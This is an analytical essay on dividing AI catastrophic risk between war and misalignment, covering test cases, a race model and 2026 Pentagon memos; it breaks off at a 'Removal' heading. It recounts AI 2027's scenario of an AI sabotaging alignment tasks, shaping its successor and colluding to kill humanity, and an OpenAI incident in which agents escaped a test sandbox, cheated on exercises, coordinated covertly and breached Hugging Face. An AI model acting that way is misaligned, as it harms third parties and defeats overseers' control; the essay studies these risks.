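# Accounting for war-accelerated misalignment when dividing AI risk among sources

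## The mixed case and what a share of AI risk means

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence usually estimate how much of it comes from each of several sources. War-accelerated misalignment is hard to assign to a single source. It refers to a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI system that someone deployed earlier, or with less testing, because of war or military competition. Such a catastrophe has two causes, and analysts from different fields classify it differently. An estimate of how much AI risk comes from war, or from misalignment, therefore depends partly on a classification choice that its author may never have stated.

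An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and operators did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a system whose confident answers pass human review even though it has learned that they are wrong. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) The paper defines misalignment more narrowly than many others do, as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. It classes harm that a system causes unknowingly as a mistake.

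Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to do harm, and the system works as they intend. A hacker who attacks a power grid with an AI system's help is misusing it.

Structural risk comes from the situation that AI creates or enters, such as competition between states, and cannot be attributed to one faulty system or one ill-meaning user. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI helps one state track another's missile submarines, the other may strike first in a crisis because it fears losing its ability to retaliate. In that case, every system has worked as designed, both governments may have had purely defensive motives, and the fighting need not involve AI.

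### What a share asserts

Someone who says "war is 20% of AI risk" is assigning to war a fifth of their total probability that AI leads to catastrophe. If that total is 10%, war accounts for 2 percentage points. The 20% doesn't measure how likely a war is or how deadly one would be. The claim also has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a period, a kind of catastrophe, and what counts as AI risk.

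Authors differ on which kind of catastrophe they mean. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of existential catastrophe, which he defines as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*). Extinction would qualify, and so would a collapse or a tyranny from which humanity never recovers. A war that killed 200 million people and left the rest to rebuild would meet the lower threshold but not Ord's. The Second World War would not meet even the lower one, since it killed about 75 million people according to *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022), which Stephen Clare posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as poppinfresh. Lowering the threshold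 probably raises war's share, since it is easier to see how a war could kill 100 million people than how it could end humanity's prospects for good.

The period a forecast covers can also change the share. Ord's estimates cover the next hundred years, while Clare's run to 2100. *Against racing to AGI* points out that the first AGI might not be misaligned badly enough to cause a catastrophe, and that the dangerous misalignment might come later, with more powerful systems. A forecast that ends in 2035 could miss most of that risk but still include a war fought over who builds AGI first.

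War's share of AI risk also depends on what counts toward the total. In the submarine example, AI made a nuclear war more likely, but the deaths came from missiles of an old design. One analyst will count that war as AI risk and another will count it as nuclear risk, so the two can agree on every probability and still report different shares for war.

Shares of AI risk add up to 100% only if each possible catastrophe is counted once. This is easy when a catastrophe has one obvious cause.

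### Four test cases

The cases below differ in what starts the trouble and in what does the killing.

| Case | What happens | What directly causes the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | A military race, without war, leads a government to keep using a system that shows signs of misalignment | The misaligned system |
| B | During a war, an army fields a command system after cutting its testing short, and the system acts against its operators | The misaligned system |
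| C | A misaligned system provokes a war | The war |
| D | People deliberately use AI weapons that work as intended | The people using the weapons |

The best-known version of case A is *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes the arrival of superhuman AI month by month and has two endings. The forecasters drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they wrote the "race" ending first, as the course of events they found most plausible. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

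In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its Chinese rival, DeepCent, by two months. By September 2027 OpenBrain relies on Agent-4, an AI system that is better at AI research than any person. Agent-4 has not absorbed the written rules its makers trained it to follow. An older model that monitors it finds that random noise improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been sabotaging them. Probes of its internal activity also keep picking up thoughts of deception and takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 until it has run more tests. After someone leaks the team's memo to the press, the White House sets up an oversight committee of officials and company leaders. The committee hears that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. It votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

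A few quick fixes remove the warning signs but leave the problem in place. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. China, now further behind and frightened by its own researchers' case that AI is misaligned, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause. The American president refuses because his side is winning. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing, and the American generals drop their reluctance to take humans out of the loop. Robot factories fill both countries with arms. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace both AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is in fact a bargain between the two misaligned systems. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills most of humanity with biological weapons, and drones kill survivors.

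The United States and China never go to war in this story. In 2027 their rivalry is one of the arguments for keeping a suspect system in use. In 2028 the influence runs the other way, as a misaligned system inflames the rivalry and thereby gains a place in the military. The other ending depends on the same 2027 decision. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) summarizes that ending, in which OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. A single story, however carefully constructed, does not give a probability for the whole class of similar cases.

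Case B replaces the race with fighting. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that states in a conflict short of a great-power war will hurry capable AI agents into military command, logistics and intelligence with less concern for their safety, especially where moving first brings an advantage. Persistent conflict makes each delay more damaging. The paper leaves uncertain whether such conflicts add more pressure than ordinary competition over AI would have produced anyway. This is a serious gap, because without added pressure there is no acceleration to attribute to the war. poppinfresh argues similarly that a great power's military might field an untested weapon, knowing some of the risk, if it were under severe combat stress or afraid of losing. The command system in case B acts against its operators, so it is clearly misaligned. If it had only misread a radar track,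 Shah and colleagues would class the result as a mistake rather than misalignment.

In case C, the misaligned system comes first and the war follows. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a possible start, in which an AGI assigned to cyber defence interprets its mandate broadly and launches pre-emptive attacks on any system it deems potentially hostile. A nuclear power that owned one of those systems could take the attack for the opening of a war and retaliate, and people would give the orders from then on.

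A shorter route is the automation of nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that leaders who overlook the limits of such systems may rely on them too heavily in a crisis. In a 2024 study described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Rivera and colleagues tested language models in simulated military planning and found that they tended to recommend pre-emptive strikes and rapid escalation, often without a clear strategic reason. This is some evidence that AI advice can push towards war, but the models are now old, and a bad recommendation in a simulation is still far from starting a war.

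Case C is also distinct from preventive war, in which a state attacks to stop an adversary from obtaining AGI. *Against racing to AGI* rightly lists that danger separately from takeover by misaligned AGI, since fear of an enemy's AGI would be enough to motivate an attack even if that AGI were perfectly obedient.

In case D, a government deploys autonomous weapons that work as intended and kill the people it wants dead, on a scale that meets the analyst's bar for catastrophe. Militaries are already working towards such weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions the American Replicator programme, which aimed at thousands of autonomous drones by 2025, and Chinese and Russian targets of 2028–2030 for major military automation. Case D is misuse in the plain sense of deliberate harm with a working system. It fits awkwardly with Shah and colleagues' version, in which the user acts against the developer's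 intent, because an arms maker expects its customers to use its weapons. The case is a useful control because misalignment plays no part in it, so any method that attributes some of case D to misalignment contains an error.

### Why two fields claim cases A and B

A misalignment researcher would attribute case A to Agent-4 and its successors. These systems had aims that their makers never wanted, nobody ordered the release of biological weapons, and systems with the right aims would not have released them however fierce the race. The same reasoning applies to the command system in case B. On this view, the natural remedies are technical, such as better oversight during training and close monitoring afterwards.

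A security analyst looks to earlier causes. With no rival two months behind, the committee would have had much less reason to keep Agent-4 running. In peacetime the army could have finished its tests. On this view, faulty systems in the field are one of the things wars and arms races tend to produce, and the remedy is diplomacy and arms control. poppinfresh counts the risk this way. His model of great-power conflict includes disasters from new military technologies, including AI, that states deploy during a war, on purpose or by accident.

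Zwetsloot and Dafoe attribute this kind of disagreement to how far back people look along the causal chain. Analysts who think in terms of misuse or accidents tend to stop at the last step, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Their example is the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had disabled the brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. An engineer and an economist could therefore name different causes of the crash and both be correct.

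Cases A and B have the same form. More facts about them would show how much the race or the war changed, but choosing a heading for each would still require a rule for cases with two causes.

The security analyst can make the point about war more carefully by calling it a risk factor, a condition that raises the chance of a catastrophe without necessarily causing it directly, much as smoking raises the chance of several diseases. A military race is a risk factor in case A, and a war is one in case B. Analysts can use the term without claiming that war directly caused the deaths. However, adding the risk from a risk factor to the risks it raises would count it twice, because those risks already include it.

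Double counting is the error of including the same possible catastrophe in two sources' figures and then adding them. Omission is the reverse error of excluding the mixed case from each source's figure on the assumption that the other figure includes it.

Published estimates often give too little detail for a reader to tell whether a risk has been counted twice or left out. Ord puts the risk from "unaligned artificial intelligence" at about 1 in 10 over the next century, and this is the only AI entry in his table. MichaelA could not work out what the figure covers. It might include only systems that act against their operators, or it might also include catastrophic mistakes, systems that obey a malicious operator, and structural risks such as destabilised nuclear strategies. Ord remarks that the builders of a powerful system may be trying to win wars instead of aligning it with human values.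 That comes close to case B, but it doesn't establish whether case B is part of the 1 in 10. If it is, anyone who adds a separate estimate for AI and war counts it twice. If it isn't, and whoever made the war estimate left it out because they assumed Ord had included it, neither estimate counts it.

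## Establish whether military urgency changed what was deployed

Before analysts decide where a mixed case belongs, they need to check that it is mixed. If an army would have fielded the same system on the same day in peacetime, after the same tests, then the war didn't change the deployment and the case isn't mixed. Analysts can't observe what would have happened in peacetime, so they can't prove the answer directly. In practice, they can write down the chain of events and look for evidence for each link.

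### The links in the chain

In cases A and B, rivalry between states makes leaders afraid of falling behind, so they shorten testing or waive a requirement. A system then goes into service with a fault that the tests missed or that leaders chose to tolerate, and the fault leads to a catastrophe.

| Link | Evidence that military urgency made a difference | Evidence that it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| From rivalry to fear of falling behind | Minutes or orders in which the decision-makers refer to an enemy's progress | The same people refer to a commercial competitor or a budget deadline |
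| From fear to less testing | An early test plan, and a later waiver that gives the enemy as the reason | The early plan already lacked the tests, or similar civilian projects dropped them too |
| From less testing to a faulty system in service | The skipped test reveals the fault when someone runs it afterwards, or leaders overrode a warning | The system passes the skipped test as well |
| From the faulty system to the catastrophe | The fault did the damage, and a delay would have allowed time for a fix | Something else did the damage, or the same fault would have done it a year later |

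The third link is especially hard to establish for misaligned systems. A faulty sensor fails its test, but a misaligned system may have learned to behave well in tests. Six more months of testing might then find nothing, in which case the war would have made the catastrophe happen sooner but not made it more likely. If a forecast ended after the date of the catastrophe with the war but before its date without the war, the whole catastrophe would still appear to be an effect of the war.

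The development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, shows how well records can document skipped tests and the harm that followed. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes the case. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic phenomenon called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that phenomenon caused a crash that killed 19 service members. But the case does not show that military urgency caused the schedule pressure. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, and Scharre mentions no alarm about an enemy's progress.

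The comparison also needs a realistic baseline for how much risk armed forces accept without urgency. Scharre reports that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war from 2006 to 2020, nearly 32% of all deaths in the services. Military institutions regard some accidents as an unavoidable part of preparing to fight. An army that fields an unreliable AI system may therefore be accepting its usual level of risk, and only risk beyond that level can count as an effect of urgency.

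### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of how fear leads to lower safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

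A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, but when *μ* is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The calculation is shortest when no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. It can expect a value of *s* if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if a rival with the same safety level wins. Winning is therefore worth an extra *se*, so the cut in safety brings an expected gain of *εse*/*μ*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of races that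 the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

The model has two other versions, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which everyone knows everyone's. With *μ* set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

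| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more competitors and more enmity both increase the danger. So does knowing more about the teams' capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak will take more risk to make up for it. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, its safety level is only 0.2 and it causes a disaster four times in five. This full-knowledge version is the closest the model comes to case A, where the committee in *AI 2027* knew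 that its rival was two months behind.

Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

An analyst can represent a war in this model as a rise in enmity. If *e* goes from 0.5 to 1 in a race between two teams that know nothing, the chance of disaster rises by 50 percentage points. If the two teams know everything, it rises by 25 points. The effect of war in this model therefore depends on what the two sides know about each other. Nobody has measured *e* or *μ* for a real race, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

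War could also affect the other quantities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, though the model concerns only those with some chance of finishing first. The paper also argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder. In the model, ignorance of capabilities is often safer, but Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can prevent the trust rivals need to agree on restraint.

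The finding that competition lowers safety depends on the assumption that precautions slow development. *Against racing to AGI* makes the same assumption and calls it central to its argument. The model also assumes that the first AI built determines the whole outcome and that no regulator or treaty restrains the teams. Who bears the harm matters too. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a later race model, developers who ignore safety save money and move faster, but they alone face the risk. That fits a company that risks a product recall better than a developer whose misaligned system could kill people on every side.

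There is some evidence that people behave roughly as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it also built up a private risk, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers conclude that unsafe choices can come from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and that appetite for risk doesn't explain them on its own. But every participant had a rival, and the groups differed only in the maximum risk. The experiment therefore can't show how many people would have chosen the unsafe option without a rival, which is the comparison that attribution requires.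 The game is also very different from military decision-making.

### Accidents in the pursuit of superiority

The race model concerns the moment when someone builds a powerful AI. Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, is more concerned with what happens once armed forces have a new technology. He wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Drawing on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems, he argues that complex and opaque new technologies will produce accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage, and that the American military will sometimes lose control of what it creates.

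Danzig thinks technological superiority doesn't solve this problem. It may deter attacks, but deterrence doesn't prevent accidents. New technology also tends to spread quickly to states with lower safety standards and less money to enforce them, and a pathogen or AI system that one of these states releases by accident could harm everyone. He thinks the usual remedy, keeping humans "in the loop", will help little and is becoming less valuable. He recommends planning for accidents, designing systems whose failures do less damage, and working with opponents to reduce the risks on their side.

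One state's restraint may therefore not be enough to prevent a war-accelerated catastrophe. Even if the United States tested everything thoroughly, a rival could copy the technology without doing so. Danzig's argument covers far more than misalignment, though, and he says nobody can reliably estimate the risks he describes. His argument gives a reason to expect the last two links in the causal chain to hold sometimes, but doesn't show how often they do.

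Danzig also does not want the military to avoid AI. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he complained that the Pentagon had heard the wake-up call about AI and now needed "to get out of bed". An official who wants faster adoption may still be unwilling to skip a test, so calls for speed are weak evidence on the second link unless they mention testing.

### The Pentagon's instructions of 2026

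One official document does mention testing. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, sent senior Pentagon leaders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department released it on 12 January, according to *Department of War AI Strategy*, a guide by the vendor Carahsoft that also gives the address of the official copy.

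The memo provides good evidence on the first link. Hegseth describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins". He wants the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

On the second link, Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers", along with data sharing, contracting and hiring. Officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board, meeting monthly, can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. The department's AI office must also arrange with vendors to have their latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and the department will treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. Hegseth complains about working with models "months or years old", so the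 30-day target would be a large change.

The plans cover combat as well as office software. One of seven priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Hegseth wanted a first demonstration of each project within six months. He also ordered metrics for deployment speed, usage, effect on missions and the objectivity of models, but no count of failures.

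The memo is weaker evidence than the quotations suggest because "imperfect alignment" may not refer to misaligned AI. Alignment often means agreement between departments or plans, and Hegseth uses "aligned" this way on the memo's first page. The sentence also appears in a passage about cycle times and adoption rates. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes the phrase to mean the alignment of AI systems, which is a natural reading, but Hegseth doesn't define it. Relying on this sentence alone is risky. The passage about testing and waivers is stronger evidence because its meaning is plain.

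The 30-day deadline starts when a company releases a model to the public, after whatever tests the company has chosen to run. The deadline therefore puts pressure on the military's own checks, such as testing whether the model behaves acceptably in a command post. A department with good automated tests could meet it without skipping any checks.

The board cannot override duties set by Congress. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS), notes that the House and Senate committee versions of the 2026 defence bill called for AI governance frameworks and for teams to oversee and assess models. Any of these requirements that became law would remain in force whatever the board decided.

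The Navy adopted the same trade-off six months later. According to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026), acting secretary Hung Cao signed a strategy that took effect immediately. One of its aims is to push decisions about risk down to the lowest level. DefenseScoop (2026) describes the strategy as seven pages long, with more than a dozen instructions. The Navy repeats the sentence about imperfect alignment almost word for word, as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*, and ties it to a "wartime footing". The Navy planned to set up an AI War Council and to begin putting generative AI on ships by the end of December 2026. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink likewise urges leaders to dismantle barriers, though these may not include safety tests.

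Oversight was understaffed while these instructions went out. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one of its offices the job of overseeing the responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported in October that the GAO had found only three of the office's 10 authorised posts filled as of February 2026. That was only a month after Hegseth's memo, so the vacancies may well predate the new policy. The department has also renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, according to GovCIO Media & Research, but the renaming is not evidence about testing.

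These documents record what leaders ordered and why, but none shows that anyone fielded an unsafe system as a result. To establish the later links in the chain, an analyst would need the Barrier Removal Board's decisions, including which requirement it waived, for which system and why. Someone would then have to run the missing test and find a fault. Until such records exist, the memo justifies a higher probability for the first two links and leaves the other two roughly unchanged.

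### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre argued in 2021 that military competition in AI didn't amount to an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more rival states. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as high as 20 to 25%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. He thought this was far too little to qualify. Private companies spent much more, but mostly on things that weren't weapons.

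If Scharre is right, an analyst should hesitate to attribute risk to an "AI arms race". But his objection weakens the causal chain less than it seems to, because the first link requires fear of falling behind, which leaders can feel at any level of spending. Scharre also warns that leaders who believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing, and that this danger could become acute in wartime.

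The spending test has also become less informative since 2021. Hegseth plans to use the hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment in American AI. A military that takes its models from commercial developers within 30 days can adopt AI very quickly while its own budget grows slowly. The Decoder, citing Business Insider, reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Its uses range from routine office work to combat operations. This growth would barely show up in Wallace's test, which looks at spending.

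Official language has changed as well. Scharre advised governments to invest in testing and to avoid talk of an arms race, because such talk might encourage other states to take shortcuts. He welcomed a 2021 Pentagon memo on "Responsible AI" as a step in that direction. Hegseth writes of "the AI arms race" and wants the department to replace what he calls utopian idealism about responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism". We can't tell from American documents whether Chinese officials have responded by testing less.

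Some of Scharre's evidence counts against the second link. Armed forces have strong reasons to want equipment they can trust, and they are often slow. Yet an organisation can be slow overall and still rush a crucial step. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, even though the programme took 25 years from concept to operational deployment. An analyst therefore can't dismiss the link just because the armed forces are slow.

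### The same haste without a war

Commercial developers also have rivals, deadlines and systems that misbehave. If competition would have led companies to deploy the same faulty system without a war, the war made little difference to what was deployed.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how far misaligned behaviour can go without any military involvement. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be solving cybersecurity exercises. Instead, they searched other people's computers for the answers and coordinated through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's own infrastructure, all without being told to.

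OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Earlier training had also rewarded some agents for cheating. The company had left out protections that it uses in its public products, partly to measure what the models could do without them. Its monitoring system wasn't running on these tests. According to OpenAI, the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

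According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team had already noticed in late May that agents were using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July the company took the compromised service offline. It resumed testing on 7 July, and a day later the agents were back on the internet. The break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings.

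An ignored warning isn't enough to establish that military urgency influenced a decision. If an army at war had restarted a suspect system after two days and then lost control of it, many analysts would have blamed the war, but OpenAI did much the same thing in peacetime. An analyst therefore needs to know how often organisations ignore such warnings without military pressure.

The incident is much weaker evidence that *commercial* pressure produces haste. OpenAI doesn't list competition among the causes. It says the leaders who handled the July alarm didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, which would be a failure of communication. A company has little reason to volunteer that it was hurrying to beat its competitors, so OpenAI's silence doesn't show that competition played no part. The outside review doesn't show this either, because it didn't cover June, when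 staff let the earlier test continue. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so this wasn't a hasty product launch. Afterwards the company paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, which suggests competition doesn't rule out slowing down.

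Commercial and military haste can also combine. Suppose a company rushes to release a model before a competitor does, leaving a hidden fault in it, and an army adopts the model three weeks later under a 30-day rule. Commercial competition caused the fault, and military urgency brought the model into the command system early. Peace between the two states would prevent the early military use but not the fault.

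It can be hard to tell which race an official means. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy* reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael has ordered the department to match the speed of the private AI sector. Hegseth's memo attributes the race partly to the pace of commercial innovation. A document like this supports the first link, but it also suggests that some of the pressure would remain without a foreign rival.

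### War as a brake

War could also slow AI down. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and a war there could leave developers on both sides short of hardware for years. Fighting could destroy data centres, and governments could divert electricity and engineers to other uses. If this delayed the most capable systems, researchers would have more time to learn how to align them, though a wartime government might not give them the money or freedom to do it.

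A chip shortage and hasty deployment could easily occur in the same war. The shortage would delay new models, but commanders would still have every model that companies had already trained. An army that can't obtain next year's system may be more eager to field this year's. An analyst therefore has to estimate war's effect on how capable the available systems are separately from its effect on how carefully people test them before use.

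The net effect of a war can greatly understate how many catastrophes hasty deployment causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misaligned systems would cause a catastrophe in 6 of 100 possible futures without a war. In the same 100 futures with a war, a chip shortage prevents 3 of those catastrophes and hasty deployment causes 5 new ones, for a total of 8. The war adds only 2 catastrophes on net, but 5 of the 8 happen only because someone deployed a system in a hurry. Those 5 are the ones that need a rule for cases with two causes.

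## Choose a rule for cases with two causes

Suppose the records show that military urgency put a misaligned system into service and that the system then caused a catastrophe. The analyst still has to decide which source or sources of risk to count the catastrophe under. Five rules cover the main options, and they give different answers even when everyone agrees on the facts.

To compare them, suppose the analyst has only two headings, misalignment and war. The war heading includes military competition without fighting, as in case A, and deliberate killing with AI weapons, as in case D.

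| Rule | Where the case goes | Cases A and B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last link | To whatever directly did the damage | Misalignment | War | War |
| First link | To whatever started the chain of events | War | Misalignment | War |
| Removal | To every source without which the catastrophe wouldn't have happened | Both, if urgency made the difference | Both, if nothing else would have started the war | War |
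| Count under both | To every source that contributed | Both | Both | War |
| Joint category | To a separate class if the catastrophe needed both sources | Joint | Joint | War |

Case D is the control, and none of the rules assigns any part of it to misalignment. Every rule treats cases A and B the same way, so the classification doesn't depend on whether the rivals have started fighting.

### Last link

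The last-link rule assigns a catastrophe to its proximate cause, meaning whatever directly did the damage. That is the misaligned successor to Agent-4 in case A and the command system in case B, so both cases count as misalignment. Case C counts as war even though a misaligned system provoked it.

The best argument for this rule is that the end of a causal chain usually leaves better evidence than the beginning. In *AI 2027*, a survivor could work out that an AI system had released the biological weapons without seeing the minutes of the committee that kept Agent-4 running. The rule also puts each case under exactly one heading, so the shares add up to 100%.

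However, the rule obscures the war's role by giving military competition no share of cases A and B. A minister who saw only that figure might conclude that arms control could do nothing to prevent those cases.

Researchers who count war deaths have a similar problem. They distinguish direct deaths, which come from weapons, from indirect deaths, which come from hunger, disease and the loss of clean water or medical care. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) estimated that the war in Yemen would have killed 377,000 people by the end of 2021, according to Manila Bulletin's *Yemen war will reach 377,000 deaths by year's end* (2021). Fighting killed more than 150,000 of them. Nearly 60% of the deaths were indirect, and most of those victims were young children. A strict last-link count would attribute a starved child's death to malnutrition instead of the war, and excluding all the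 indirect deaths would cut the war's total by more than half.

An analyst can't correct for this with a standard multiplier, because the proportion of indirect deaths differs greatly between wars. *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment*, a 2025 overview, cites studies of the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which about 95% of deaths did not come from weapons. In Gaza, indirect deaths made up only about 10% of the total from October 2023 to early January 2025. Using a field survey, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* that there were about 75,200 violent deaths in that period and 8,540 non-violent deaths beyond what pre-war trends would have produced. The harm that war does through misaligned AI could likewise be much larger or much smaller than the harm it does with weapons.

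### First link

The first-link rule assigns a catastrophe to its underlying cause, which is whatever started the chain of events. Cases A and B count as war under this rule because rivalry came first, and case C counts as misalignment.

National statistics on causes of death use a version of this rule. According to *Cause of death*, a page from the World Health Organization (WHO), an international conference agreed in 1948 that the main tables should show the underlying cause. WHO defines this as the illness or injury that started the chain of events leading to death or, for accidents and attacks, the circumstances in which the person was fatally hurt. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022), which instructs the people who code death certificates, gives the example of someone who trips on a carpet, breaks a hip and dies of pneumonia. The pneumonia is the immediate cause of death, but the coder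 takes the fall as the starting point.

WHO chose the underlying cause because public health measures prevent deaths by breaking the chain of events. The same reasoning is the strongest argument for applying the first-link rule to AI. If rivalry sets off the rushed deployment, the fault and the disaster, ending the rivalry prevents all three.

But causal chains have no natural beginning. The carpet was loose for some reason, and rivalry between states has causes too, such as old territorial disputes or a leader's need to look strong at home. AI is sometimes one of those causes. In case C, a misaligned system provokes a war, so the case counts as misalignment. If someone then discovers that an arms race had led the government to field that system early, the case counts as war instead. If an older misaligned system had stirred up the arms race, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*, the case counts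 as misalignment again.

WHO deals with this by deciding in advance where coders stop tracing causes back. Coders may not treat any other condition as the cause of a suicide, so a suicide that followed years of severe depression is still counted as suicide. Under some instructions, coders select a later condition in the chain. If hardening of the arteries throughout the body leads to hardening of the heart's arteries and then to a heart attack, the coder records the heart attack. WHO accepts that some of its rules may be medically wrong. It wants the most useful statistics for public health, and it asks countries not to correct apparent errors themselves because their figures would no longer be comparable with other countries' figures.

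Analysts of AI risk could adopt a similar convention by agreeing on a short list of sources and assigning each case to the earliest one that appears within, say, five years before deployment. The five-year limit would be arbitrary, but two analysts with the same facts would get the same answer. Such a convention is most useful to an organisation that collects many cases over a long period, but AI catastrophes like those in cases A to D have so far occurred only in scenarios.

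### Removal

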